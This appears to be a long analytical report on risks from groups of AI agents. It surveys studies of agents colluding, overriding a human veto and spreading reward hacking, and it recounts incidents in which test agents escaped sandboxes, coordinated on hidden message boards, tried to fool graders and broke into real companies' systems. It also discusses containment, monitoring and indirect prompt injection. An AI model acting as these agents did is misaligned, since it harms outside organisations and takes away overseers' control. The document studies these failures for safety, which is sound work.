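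Economists had found similar behavior in much simpler software. Hammond and colleagues cite Calvano and colleagues (2020) as evidence that pricing algorithms sometimes learn to collude, and they stress that this can happen even if no developer intends it, because collusion is profitable. They also describe a case outside the laboratory, in which German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Investigators later found that adoption had raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two competitors.

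### When agents that accept correction stop doing so

The conflicts above arise from different goals, but a group can also escape human control when its members all have the same goal. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves this for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let a person correct it or switch it off.

Their starting point is an earlier model of a single agent that is considering an action of unknown value *u*. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve the action or veto it. The person knows *u* but sometimes makes mistakes, and approves with probability

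*e*^(*u*/*β*) / (*e*^(*u*/*β*) + 1),

where a larger *β* means more mistakes. Waiting protects against a harmful action, at the risk that the person will veto a good one. If the agent's estimate of *u* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, it prefers to wait whenever |*μ*| ≤ *σ*²/2*β*. An agent that is unsure of itself and trusts the person's judgment therefore defers.

Now suppose two agents working under one marketing manager each control an advertising campaign. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, and the total value is 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. With *σ* = 1 and *β* = 1, the threshold for a single agent is 0.5, so either agent would defer if the other switched itself off. The table gives the value each agent expects from each combination of choices, with agent 1's figure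 first.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 switches off, agent 1 prefers waiting (0.49) to acting (0.48). If agent 2 waits, agent 1 does better by acting (0.41 against 0.39). Agent 2 would then act too, since that gives it 0.10 instead of 0.03, and agent 1 would still prefer to act (−0.10 against −0.18). Both campaigns therefore launch without the manager's approval, the only outcome in which neither agent would want to change its choice alone. Each agent acts because, if it waits, the manager might mistakenly run only the other's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

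In general, an agent decides whether to defer based on what its action adds to the other's. For agent 1 in the example, this is 0.4*u*₁ − 0.4*u*₂, which has an expected value of 0.384. The uncertainty is also smaller, which lowers the threshold for deferring from 0.5 to 0.16. If the values of two actions add up, an agent's contribution is the same whatever the other does, and a group defers exactly when each member would defer alone. Any interaction between the actions removes this guarantee. If launching both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign will expect to contribute 0.55 and stop deferring.

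Agrawal and colleagues call the case of simple addition "knife-edge", but a group can lose the guarantee without failing. For example, an agent that expects only 0.2 from its campaign would see a contribution of 0.35 with the same bonus and still defer to the manager when the other agent acts.

The proof also assumes that the agents choose at the same moment, cannot talk, and know what each other believes. It assumes that they can override the manager and that the manager makes mistakes. If the manager always chose the best option, waiting could never be worse than acting. A company could avoid the problem, however its agents reasoned, by giving them no way to override the manager. The result is about idealised agents, and nobody has yet shown that language models reason this way about a veto.

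In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues give a simpler example that lies outside the formal model. Two countries each have an AI system that watches for cyberattacks. Each country gets a payoff of 6 if both systems wait for human approval, and 3 if both act without it. If only one system acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system should therefore wait if it expects the other to wait, and act if it expects the other to act. For both to wait, each must be willing to defer to humans and also have a reason to believe that the other will.

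### Losing a constraint when dividing the work

Dividing a task among agents can remove a safeguard even if every agent cooperates. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with organisations of agents running on the same model. In ten tasks, a consultancy advised a client on a problem that US regulators had accused a real company of solving illegally. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, which a real lender had allegedly pursued through discriminatory loans. In two more tasks, a software team built a news recommender that could win more views by promoting misinformation, and a hospital system that could save money by leaving possible sepsis cases untreated.

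Organisations of Claude Opus 4.1 agents served the business goal better than single agents but behaved less ethically. On a scale from 0 to 1, the consultancies scored 0.55 higher for business value and 0.48 lower for ethics. A language model graded the proposals against the published principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude. Single agents refused the job more often, and a refusal earned full marks for ethics. This explains some of the ethics gap, but 78% of it remained when the researchers left refusals out. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also found the organisations' work less ethical, rating it 0.38 compared with 0.72 for the single agents' work.

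The transcripts suggest how this happened. A manager agent split up the task, and agents with narrow jobs, such as web searches or financial projections, did them without considering the whole plan. Some agents with broader roles objected by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. An agent building the news recommender alone usually added rules to filter out dubious articles, while teams almost never did. The same could happen in the financial-report example if a client told Agent A to use only public information and Agent A did not pass this restriction on to Agent B.

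This failure does not fit neatly into the three types. The agents achieved their common goal but dropped a constraint on how they were supposed to achieve it. Changing the organisation's structure made little difference across 90 variants, and adding reviews alone did not eliminate the problem. Shen and colleagues conclude that designers of such an organisation have to make sure that constraints are preserved when the work is divided.

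### How cheating spreads

Agents can also pick up bad conduct from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, in which agents cheat to pass an automatic check. Each agent had a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to report a task they could not complete. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it took part in.

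When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams where they could read a record of the code their teammates had submitted and see whether it had been accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In another test, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that saw them in the record still cheated. For accepted cheats, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat lowered copying from 96% to 68%.

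Agents seem to have copied cheats for two reasons. An accepted cheat looks permitted, and agents often gave acceptance as their reason for copying. A stuck agent can also learn from the record how to pass a test that honest code cannot pass, which would explain why agents copied rejected cheats too.

Neither of these strictly requires a team. When Vaid presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate. Among lone agents, 30 of 68 cheated because of one sentence in the instructions, which said that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. A developer could therefore find much of this weakness by testing one agent, if the test included a record of accepted cheating. A team adds a way for such a record to arise and reach other agents.

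To test how far cheating would spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Agents saw the previous round's code from six neighbours but weren't told whether it had been accepted. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid chose where the cheating started but not which agents later had cheating neighbours, so other differences between the agents may explain part of the gap.

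In the networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12%. In the smaller teams, after a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no label on the cheat, but 82% did if the record marked the cheat as accepted. An automatic check that approves bad work can therefore undo much of what honest agents do to stop it.

### Whether better models would solve the problem

The main objection to this evidence is that the settings are artificial. Most of the groups consisted of copies of one model, while real networks will be more varied. The researchers also built in the faulty test, the clashing instructions or the temptation to cut corners. Developers can train models on such situations once they know about them, so the failures may be faults of particular models rather than a lasting feature of groups.

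Several results support the objection, including the high truce rate of Mythos 5. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. About four fifths of the agents in those experiments ran on a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Even in those experiments, cheating did not always carry over to new problems. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. In a different experiment, agents were more likely to cheat again on a new problem within the same conversation, but the difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes.

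The gap that Shen and colleagues found also shrank with a newer model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05 for the consultancies and from 0.15 to 0.01 for the hospital team. But for the news team it stayed at 0.14, because the new model improved single agents and teams by the same amount. GPT models showed a gap in only a few scenarios, although for GPT-4.1 this was partly because single agents already scored badly.

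Of the studies in this section, *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a null result. It tested whether harmful ideas can spread between agents by persuasion, using an automated search to write messages that would make an agent adopt an idea and pass it on. If each meeting between two agents transmits the idea with probability *p*, it can spread exponentially once each agent meets more than 1/*p* others. Some messages spread through a six-agent programming team and along chains of agents whose conversations were erased between meetings. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, and a short warning in an agent's instructions stopped almost all transmission. On a simulated social network, the search found no message that spread successfully by persuasion alone. On Moltbook, a real social network for agents, the researchers found several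 attempts to spread ideas, but none was very successful.

They call the risk "real but currently limited". Newer models tended to resist better, but not always. GPT-5.4 was about as likely as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to pass on messages that told agents to carry out an action. A message also spread moderately well on the simulated network when it came with a conventional computer virus that rewrote the agent's instructions. Resistance to strange ideas also doesn't imply resistance to cheating. These messages worked only if agents accepted something unrelated to their work, whereas Vaid's agents saw a solution to the problem they were stuck on.

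Better training may also involve trade-offs. Anderson describes how Claude models began to lie, form cartels and threaten rivals in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this behavior to training for business tasks and training to resist hostile agents, and it disappeared when the company left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8. A developer can therefore remove a group failure by changing how it trains one model, but training meant to protect agents from each other can also cause such failures.

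Agents also have difficulty knowing how much to trust each other. Anthropic had agents choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. When that scout lied most often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. More suspicion would help in this case, but it would hurt in the earlier experiment, where agents had to believe the one colleague who knew a decisive fact. Anthropic points out that people handle this problem with institutions such as reputation and courts, which agents mostly lack.

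Instructing agents to behave better can also increase harmful group behavior. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) gave safety instructions to more of the agents in groups of ten. This lowered a measure of harmful group behavior in English but raised it in Japanese. The increase appeared in only some of the three model families. Some of the models were small and old, and the study changed the agents' instructions, not their training, so it provides little evidence about current training methods.

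Training seems most likely to help when an agent could recognise the right action by itself, such as reporting a faulty test or refusing to fix prices. It can do less when each agent acts reasonably and the harm comes from how their actions combine, as with price matching or a crowded queue. The agents on Anthropic's server lacked a decision about whose instructions should prevail, which training could not supply. The server's owner could have made that decision before any of them started work.

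## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as a real case

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which the company meant to keep apart, began working together and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody planned for this group to form, unlike in the experiments above, where researchers created the conditions in which a group might fail.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. Each task specifies a flaw in a program, and the agent must use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. But the agents all installed software from one internal service, and they found ways to use it to leave messages for one another and reach the internet.

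### From a missing file to a break-in

The messages began two months earlier, on a task unrelated to hacking. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traces the first one to a training run on 12 May, when an agent that needed a protein database file left a note asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By late May some agents had reached the internet, and by late June some had administrator rights over the shared service.

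OpenAI staff saw parts of this at the time. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the board, and they advised that the run could continue. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, incidentally erasing the messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the crash did not realise that agents had been coordinating.

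By 8 July agents had set up new boards. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the nonprofit Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests used the main board by 13 July. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking anything. They didn't rely on this, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed a grader would examine their records and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. The group then spent much of its effort trying to find a way to fool this grader.

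Some agents identified Hugging Face as a possible source of clues. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face login credentials that had leaked online, and over the next three days about 700 agents joined the attack. By OpenAI's count, they ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the group stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

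The agents gained nothing by it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so they could have passed with the flags they already had.

### How the story came out

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous agent system carried out from start to finish. The company used its own AI to detect and analyse the intrusion. The intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

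OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, while investigating an alert about agents attacking its own network. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement the next day and described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to the test. The statement did not mention that the agents had organised themselves. On 25 July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency". According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, he asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence and to release the details of the attack for others to study.

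The coordination became public on 5 August, when OpenAI researchers said at the Black Hat security conference that agents had been using improvised message boards since May, had called themselves a "swarm", and had kept attacking OpenAI's systems after losing access to Hugging Face. Willison, a software developer who had written about the talk, found little new in OpenAI's later report and thought METR's biggest revelation was the size of the group.

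METR also revised the account of the agents' goals. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, about 60 were mainly trying to understand the grader, and about 30 were mainly trying to get solutions or other agents' records. These figures are rough. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long or close to it, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model was involved in the incident, made mistakes, and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says that no redaction it left unexplained affected its conclusions.

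### How unusual the conditions were

To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI left out the filters that normally block dangerous cyber tasks and used models that were less likely to refuse them. The tests also lacked the second model that reviews risky actions in OpenAI's products, and the company's monitoring of agents' written reasoning had concentrated on coding work rather than research runs. Its network security monitoring was on and produced the alerts in June and July, so Anderson's statement that OpenAI had disabled monitoring is imprecise.

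OpenAI says that its current monitoring of reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also says that, in a new test, the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT reduced a model's tendency to attack outside its task by as much as a hundredfold or more. METR did not assess either claim because safeguards were outside its remit. The test result also may not predict what a model would do after reading hundreds of messages from other agents.

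The tasks and the main model were unusual too. The tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Some agents had enough computation to keep working for days.

None of this explains why agents contact one another. The request for a protein file came from a training task, not a cyber test. In a separate case that came to light later, OpenAI agents doing timed web research made about 17,000 edits to a dormant programming wiki under more than 3,700 names. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) describes how the agents shared answers and ways around their restrictions, although they were supposed to have read-only access to the internet.

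The behaviour has also appeared outside OpenAI. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that instances of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had coordinated across separate test runs. According to Anderson, they communicated through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. Mythos 5 also pressed the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. Anderson considers this coordination less serious than the OpenAI agents', but it weakens an explanation based only on one company's research model.

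### Whether the group changed its members

Some agents cited their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. One recognised that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes another that hesitated for the same reason until a peer posted "GO" and gave it six minutes. Of the 100 agents in METR's sample, 25 were acting partly on an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group.

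The agents also built directly on one another's discoveries. The agent that found the leaked credentials posted them for everyone. When the same agent later found a way to extract files from Hugging Face's servers, another reproduced it and published the method. Hundreds of agents then dropped other work to join in. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

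That may reflect strong social influence, or the board may have gathered agents that were already inclined to misbehave. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Earlier incidents support the second explanation. On 8 May, before there was any message board, a lone agent tried to break through the shared service to reach files it needed. Five days later, another used a leaked Hugging Face credential to search for a file. Nearly all the agents in July also ran on the same model, and might have made the same choice separately once they knew an attack would work.

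Selection explains well which agents came to the board, but it explains less well why agents gave up their own chances of success for the group. Some volunteered for experiments that could end their runs, and others recruited these volunteers by arguing that they had little left to lose. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run early, until others told it to sacrifice itself. An agent that only wanted to cheat on its own task would have had no reason to agree.

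An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would give copies of one model the same impossible task and randomly assign them to see no messages, only the technical discoveries, or the full board, including other agents' plans and encouragement. If the discoveries alone led to as many attacks as the full board, peers' conduct would matter little. Another group of agents, with solvable tasks and no sign of cheating, would test whether contact can corrupt agents that would not have sought out the board. Vaid's laboratory work on the spread of cheating suggests that it can, but the stakes there were much lower.

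OpenAI could also use its existing records to form a comparison group, which METR lacked because it studied only agents that had used the board. The group would consist of agents that faced the same impossible tasks but never found the board. The comparison would be imperfect, since those agents may have been less inclined to explore. Rerunning the main model would be harder, because OpenAI has deactivated it and locked away its weights. The Decoder reports that METR also favours experiments that remove parts of the training data to find what causes such behaviour. OpenAI suspects that training agents to collaborate through an official tool taught them to seek out collaborators without it. Removing that training would test this idea and show whether agents are already disposed to follow others when they reach the board.

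### A training problem or a crowd under pressure

Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sees the case mainly as a warning about how companies train agents. Training a model to act as a subordinate to an orchestrator may make it too ready to drop its own task for one that a group assigns. If many copies share this weakness, one event could trigger it in all of them at once, even if none has a lasting hostile goal. Anderson therefore wants monitors to run on different models from the agents they watch, ideally from different model families.

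Anderson also predicts that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them, because ambitious agents need more help and groups with persistent goals survive attempts to remove them. The evidence is mixed. The agents did look for help after getting stuck, but their final aim was still to pass a test. They became more ambitious only about means, and 66 of the 100 agents in METR's sample wanted credentials or infrastructure that might be useful to the group. The board's return after OpenAI erased it is weak evidence that a persistent group survived, because the agent that founded the main July board did not know of an earlier one. The habit of using a board probably survived in the model's weights, since OpenAI had trained the model during the months when agents were using the first board.

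Simon, who works at Microsoft Security and previously studied communication in disasters, compares the agents to people whose phones and official channels have failed. Such people gather on whatever channel still works, invent rules for using it and take risks for strangers. The agents did much the same, agreeing on signals for pausing or vetoing an action. One coordinator issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The comparison describes how the group organised itself better than it explains why. People in a disaster have lost a channel they were entitled to use, but OpenAI never meant these agents to have one. Simon also accepts that training may have produced the behaviour.

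Simon more usefully separates three questions: whether a group coordinates well, whether its beliefs are true, and whether it stays within its authority. This group coordinated fairly well, though agents sometimes overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to pause. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for doing so. A signature could confirm who had sent a message but not whether it was true. The mistaken belief about the grader persisted, and better coordination only helped the agents act on it.

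Both readings concern authority. Anderson worries that agents defer to a group, and here the group sometimes took the place of the people in charge. One agent asked the board for permission to email a dataset's owner from a hijacked account, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as deceptive. A different agent saw no objections on the board and took that as permission to explore what stolen credentials could access. A few agents refused to join the attack or limited their part in it. Across all the transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

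### A collective outside any market

Tomašev and colleagues worry most about networks that span many companies, where nobody can see the whole network. In this case, OpenAI had built the models, owned every agent and could read their transcripts, but it still missed the group for two months. Because it owned all the agents, OpenAI could shut everything down once it understood what was happening. By 25 July it had stopped all use of the main model.

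The group could do things that no member could do alone, though it was not patchwork AGI, since nearly all its members were copies of one model. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it cannot watch its own grading. Agents on the board got around this by leaving behind programs that reported to the others, and one report revealed part of the command that started the grader. METR believes that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached some of the group's results. However, the group never found the general method of cheating it was looking for, and METR could not tell how much of the coordination was a distraction.

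METR found a few cases of agents trading favours, but most agents shared what they knew without getting anything in return. Fines or a loss of reputation might have had little effect on agents that were willing to fail their own tasks, particularly those that thought they had already failed.

Other agents could still use what the stopped agents had learned. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that the earlier ones had left in the shared service and used it to regain administrator access, without any contact between the two groups. The service had been installed to deliver software, and nobody had considered that agents might communicate through it. An agent market can apply its rules only to dealings that pass through it, so its designers would also have to find and close off every other system that its members share.

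## Separating an agent market from the outside world

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), the earlier paper behind the agent market, uses "sandbox economy" to mean any set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. It sorts these economies by origin and permeability. Origin is whether people design the economy for a purpose or it arises as a by-product of many companies adopting agents. Permeability is how far events inside the economy can affect the outside world, and vice versa. The table gives an example of each combination.

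| | Largely sealed | Permeable |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | A simulated market that researchers build to study price-fixing | A supervised market where agents write financial reports for real clients, with checks on whatever enters or leaves |
| Arising by itself | Agents that begin paying one another in computing credits that no outside business accepts | Agents that find one another on the open web and spend their users' money |

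An unplanned but sealed economy is the hardest of the four to picture. Tomašev and colleagues suggest only that practical obstacles to payment between people and AI systems might keep some natural separation. In an unplanned and fully permeable economy, agents would take part in the ordinary human economy, and the researchers think current trends lead there.

No one acting alone can change how permeable agent markets become, because that depends on what everyone does. Suppose nine marketplaces check every payment that agents make to the outside and a tenth does not. Owners who want faster payments will move their agents to the tenth, and the other nine will lose business.

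Permeability also comes in degrees, and giving agents their own currency is one way to lower it. In an example from the same paper, two personal assistants want the same holiday accommodation for their users, and one gives way in return for a payment in agent currency, which it can spend on later requests. The payment stays inside the market and only the booking leaves it. If the currency collapsed, the users' bank balances would not be directly affected. But to be worth much, the currency would have to be exchangeable for ordinary money at some point, and a crisis could spread through that exchange. The researchers therefore want the exchange to be regulated, with some human oversight.

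Even a well-guarded boundary protects the outside world less as the market grows. If most companies bought their accounting from agents in one market, a breakdown there would hurt them by interrupting that service, even if nothing harmful crossed the boundary.

### What passes through the gate

A completely sealed market would protect well against agents escaping or outsiders manipulating them, but it would be useless for trade. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues instead propose a permeable market in which the designers define, monitor and control every channel to the outside. The market would be separated from real financial systems and critical infrastructure as well as the open internet.

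The first step is to control what agents can read. In the financial-report example, Agent B would send its request to a gateway instead of searching the web. The gateway is a program that connects the market to vetted sources, such as a regulator's database of company filings. This limits what Agent B can find. It also prevents a less obvious leak, since even a request for a web page sends information to whoever runs the site.

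Vetted sources can still contain hostile text. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or shared database, and an agent that retrieves them obeys as if they came from someone with authority. The market's operators therefore have to screen incoming text and monitor what agents do after reading it.

Each agent also runs in its own local sandbox and can interact with the rest of the market only after passing safety checks in that sandbox. Tomašev and colleagues accept that strict containment of a single agent may not be fully achievable, so the outer boundary is needed in case a sandbox fails.

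Further walls divide the market into sub-markets. An agent in a sub-market for running code could reach an agent in a sub-market for data access only through a monitored gateway, which the designers deliberately make slow or troublesome to use. Agent D, which runs code, would get its figures through the gateway and could not search for other data. The wall separates these abilities because an agent that could both read confidential records and run any program could copy the records by itself, without making a request that someone could monitor.

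These walls also hinder the handoffs between different kinds of specialist, which are the source of any patchwork capability. A slow gateway would hold back useful combinations of skills as much as dangerous ones.

The last control applies to outputs that leave the market. Tomašev and colleagues list code execution, financial transactions and outside communications as outputs that a person should check before they affect real systems. Agent C could pass revenue figures to another agent in the market without approval, but Agent A would need a person's approval to email the finished report to the client or pay for a subscription.

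### Value and harm use the same channels

Clients pay for a financial report so that they can act on it. If the figures are wrong, or if an agent has slanted them, the harm occurs when the client acts. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem: the market has economic value only because it can affect the world, and every channel that lets it do so could also let out a dangerous capability or form part of a chain of failures. Designers can narrow these channels, but any channel that lets useful work out can also let harm out.

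Commercial pressure tends to widen agents' access. Engineers at Anthropic write that a year earlier the company would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine because it makes developers more productive. They divide the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have lowered the likelihood, but each new permission increases the possible damage. Expected harm is the product of the two, so if safeguards cut the chance of failure to a fifth of its previous level and new access makes a failure ten times as damaging, expected harm doubles even though the agents have become more reliable.

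The engineers propose capping the damage by controlling the agent's environment. For a market, that could mean limiting how much money leaves per day or how many messages an agent may send out. These limits would apply even if nobody recognised a particular payment or message as harmful.

### How many approvals people can give

Human approval is the control that scales worst. Imagine a market of 1,000 agents in which each takes one action a minute that needs approval. That makes 60,000 actions an hour. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each can handle 120 an hour, so the market needs 500 reviewers. In general, the number of reviewers is

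*N* × *r* × *e* × *t* / 3,600,

where *N* is the number of agents, *r* the gated actions each takes per hour, *e* the share that goes to a person and *t* the seconds spent on each. An automatic filter that escalates only 1% of actions cuts the requirement to five.

Five reviewers is a bare minimum, because it assumes that requests arrive evenly and reviewers never pause. Covering all 168 hours of the week with people who work 40 would take about 21 staff. This is still affordable, but people would see only 600 of the 60,000 actions each hour, and the safety of the rest would depend on the filter. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, or six an hour, and the filter catches 95% of those, about seven harmful actions a day would go through without human review. The reviewers' job would also be dull and difficult, because fewer than one in a hundred of the actions they saw would be harmful and they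 would have half a minute to judge each one.

Agents could make that job harder. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a highly capable system might manipulate its reviewers or overwhelm them. If the agents in this example tripled the number of escalated requests, the same five people would have ten seconds for each. The 95% figure would also not hold once agents discovered what the filter misses, particularly if they shared this with one another, as OpenAI's agents shared the methods they used against Hugging Face.

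### How test agents reached real systems

Cybersecurity tests are a simpler case of the same problem because no useful output has to leave them, yet several have leaked. After OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, Anthropic searched its own records and by September had found four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular, which built the test environments. The misunderstanding had left a path to the internet open without either company knowing. The models could therefore get out without exploiting a software flaw, whereas OpenAI's agents had needed a previously unknown one.

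In one test, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website. Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. All four recognised at some point that the system was real, and none stopped for that reason. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. To do so, it tried and failed to obtain money for a phone number, then found an email provider that PyPI had not blocked. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from it to extend the attack. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

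The fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January but was discovered only in August, because the first search of about 141,000 runs had missed a set of transcripts. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by late July had noticed nothing themselves.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. It withdrew much of that defence in its September assessment. Researchers reran the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 usually continued when the signs that it was on the real internet became clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. The research model's original decision to stop appeared to be luck, since it continued in most reruns. Opus 4.7 was easier to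 influence, and attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

Failed isolation and the models' conduct both seem necessary to explain the incidents. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, which is good evidence for isolation as a safeguard. But the models' conduct, which varied a good deal between models, determined how much harm followed from the mistake. Anthropic later raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after disclosures of this kind.

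The monitoring tests are directly relevant to the filter in the approval calculation. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour. The classifiers that check agents' actions in its coding product would have blocked two of the three incidents it studied closely. Another set of monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the event, missed the PyPI attack because the monitor accepted Mythos 5's mistaken argument that it was in a simulation. A filter that judges actions partly by the agent's explanation can therefore repeat the agent's mistake.

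Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August 2026 and The Indian Express in September. In the tests where copies of Mythos 5 had coordinated across runs, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice then. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The Institute has since changed the practice.

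An agent market would have many more gateways to the outside world than a test environment, and many companies would probably maintain them. If each of 100 gateways had a 1% chance of being set up wrongly, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one being open would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. All four of Anthropic's incidents involved one supplier, which suggests that real errors cluster. A market might therefore go longer without a breach and then have several at once. The agents in those incidents worked alone, but in a market, the first agent to get through an open gateway could tell the others about it.

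### Whether agents leave when they can

Some gateways will fail, so it matters what agents do when they notice. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic built to measure this. An agent gets a routine software task inside a sandbox that the researchers have deliberately weakened. Something that would help, such as a file or a login credential, is outside the sandbox, but the task neither tells the agent to leave nor gives it permission to. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) explains that all 26 kinds of weakened sandbox run inside a hardened outer one, so that no real system is at risk. Combining the weakened sandboxes with different temptations gives more than 1,700 scenarios. The models run without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

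The results depend heavily on what one counts. In *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, Faisal (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Only 0.6% to 1.6% of their scenarios involved using outside material in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. Faisal also reports a separate escape test of more than 1,800 scenarios, in which Mythos 5 used outside material in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

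That is a large improvement within one year's models, though Anthropic has not fully established the cause. Every scenario contains both a hole and a reason to go through it, so the figures do not estimate how often agents escape in ordinary use. For a market, the rate of reaching outside may matter more than the rate of misuse. If 20 agents independently came across the same hole and each had a 21% chance of trying it, the chance that at least one would try it would be 99%. Copies of one model would not decide independently, so the real chance would be lower, but a weakness that many agents encounter is unlikely to stay undiscovered for long.

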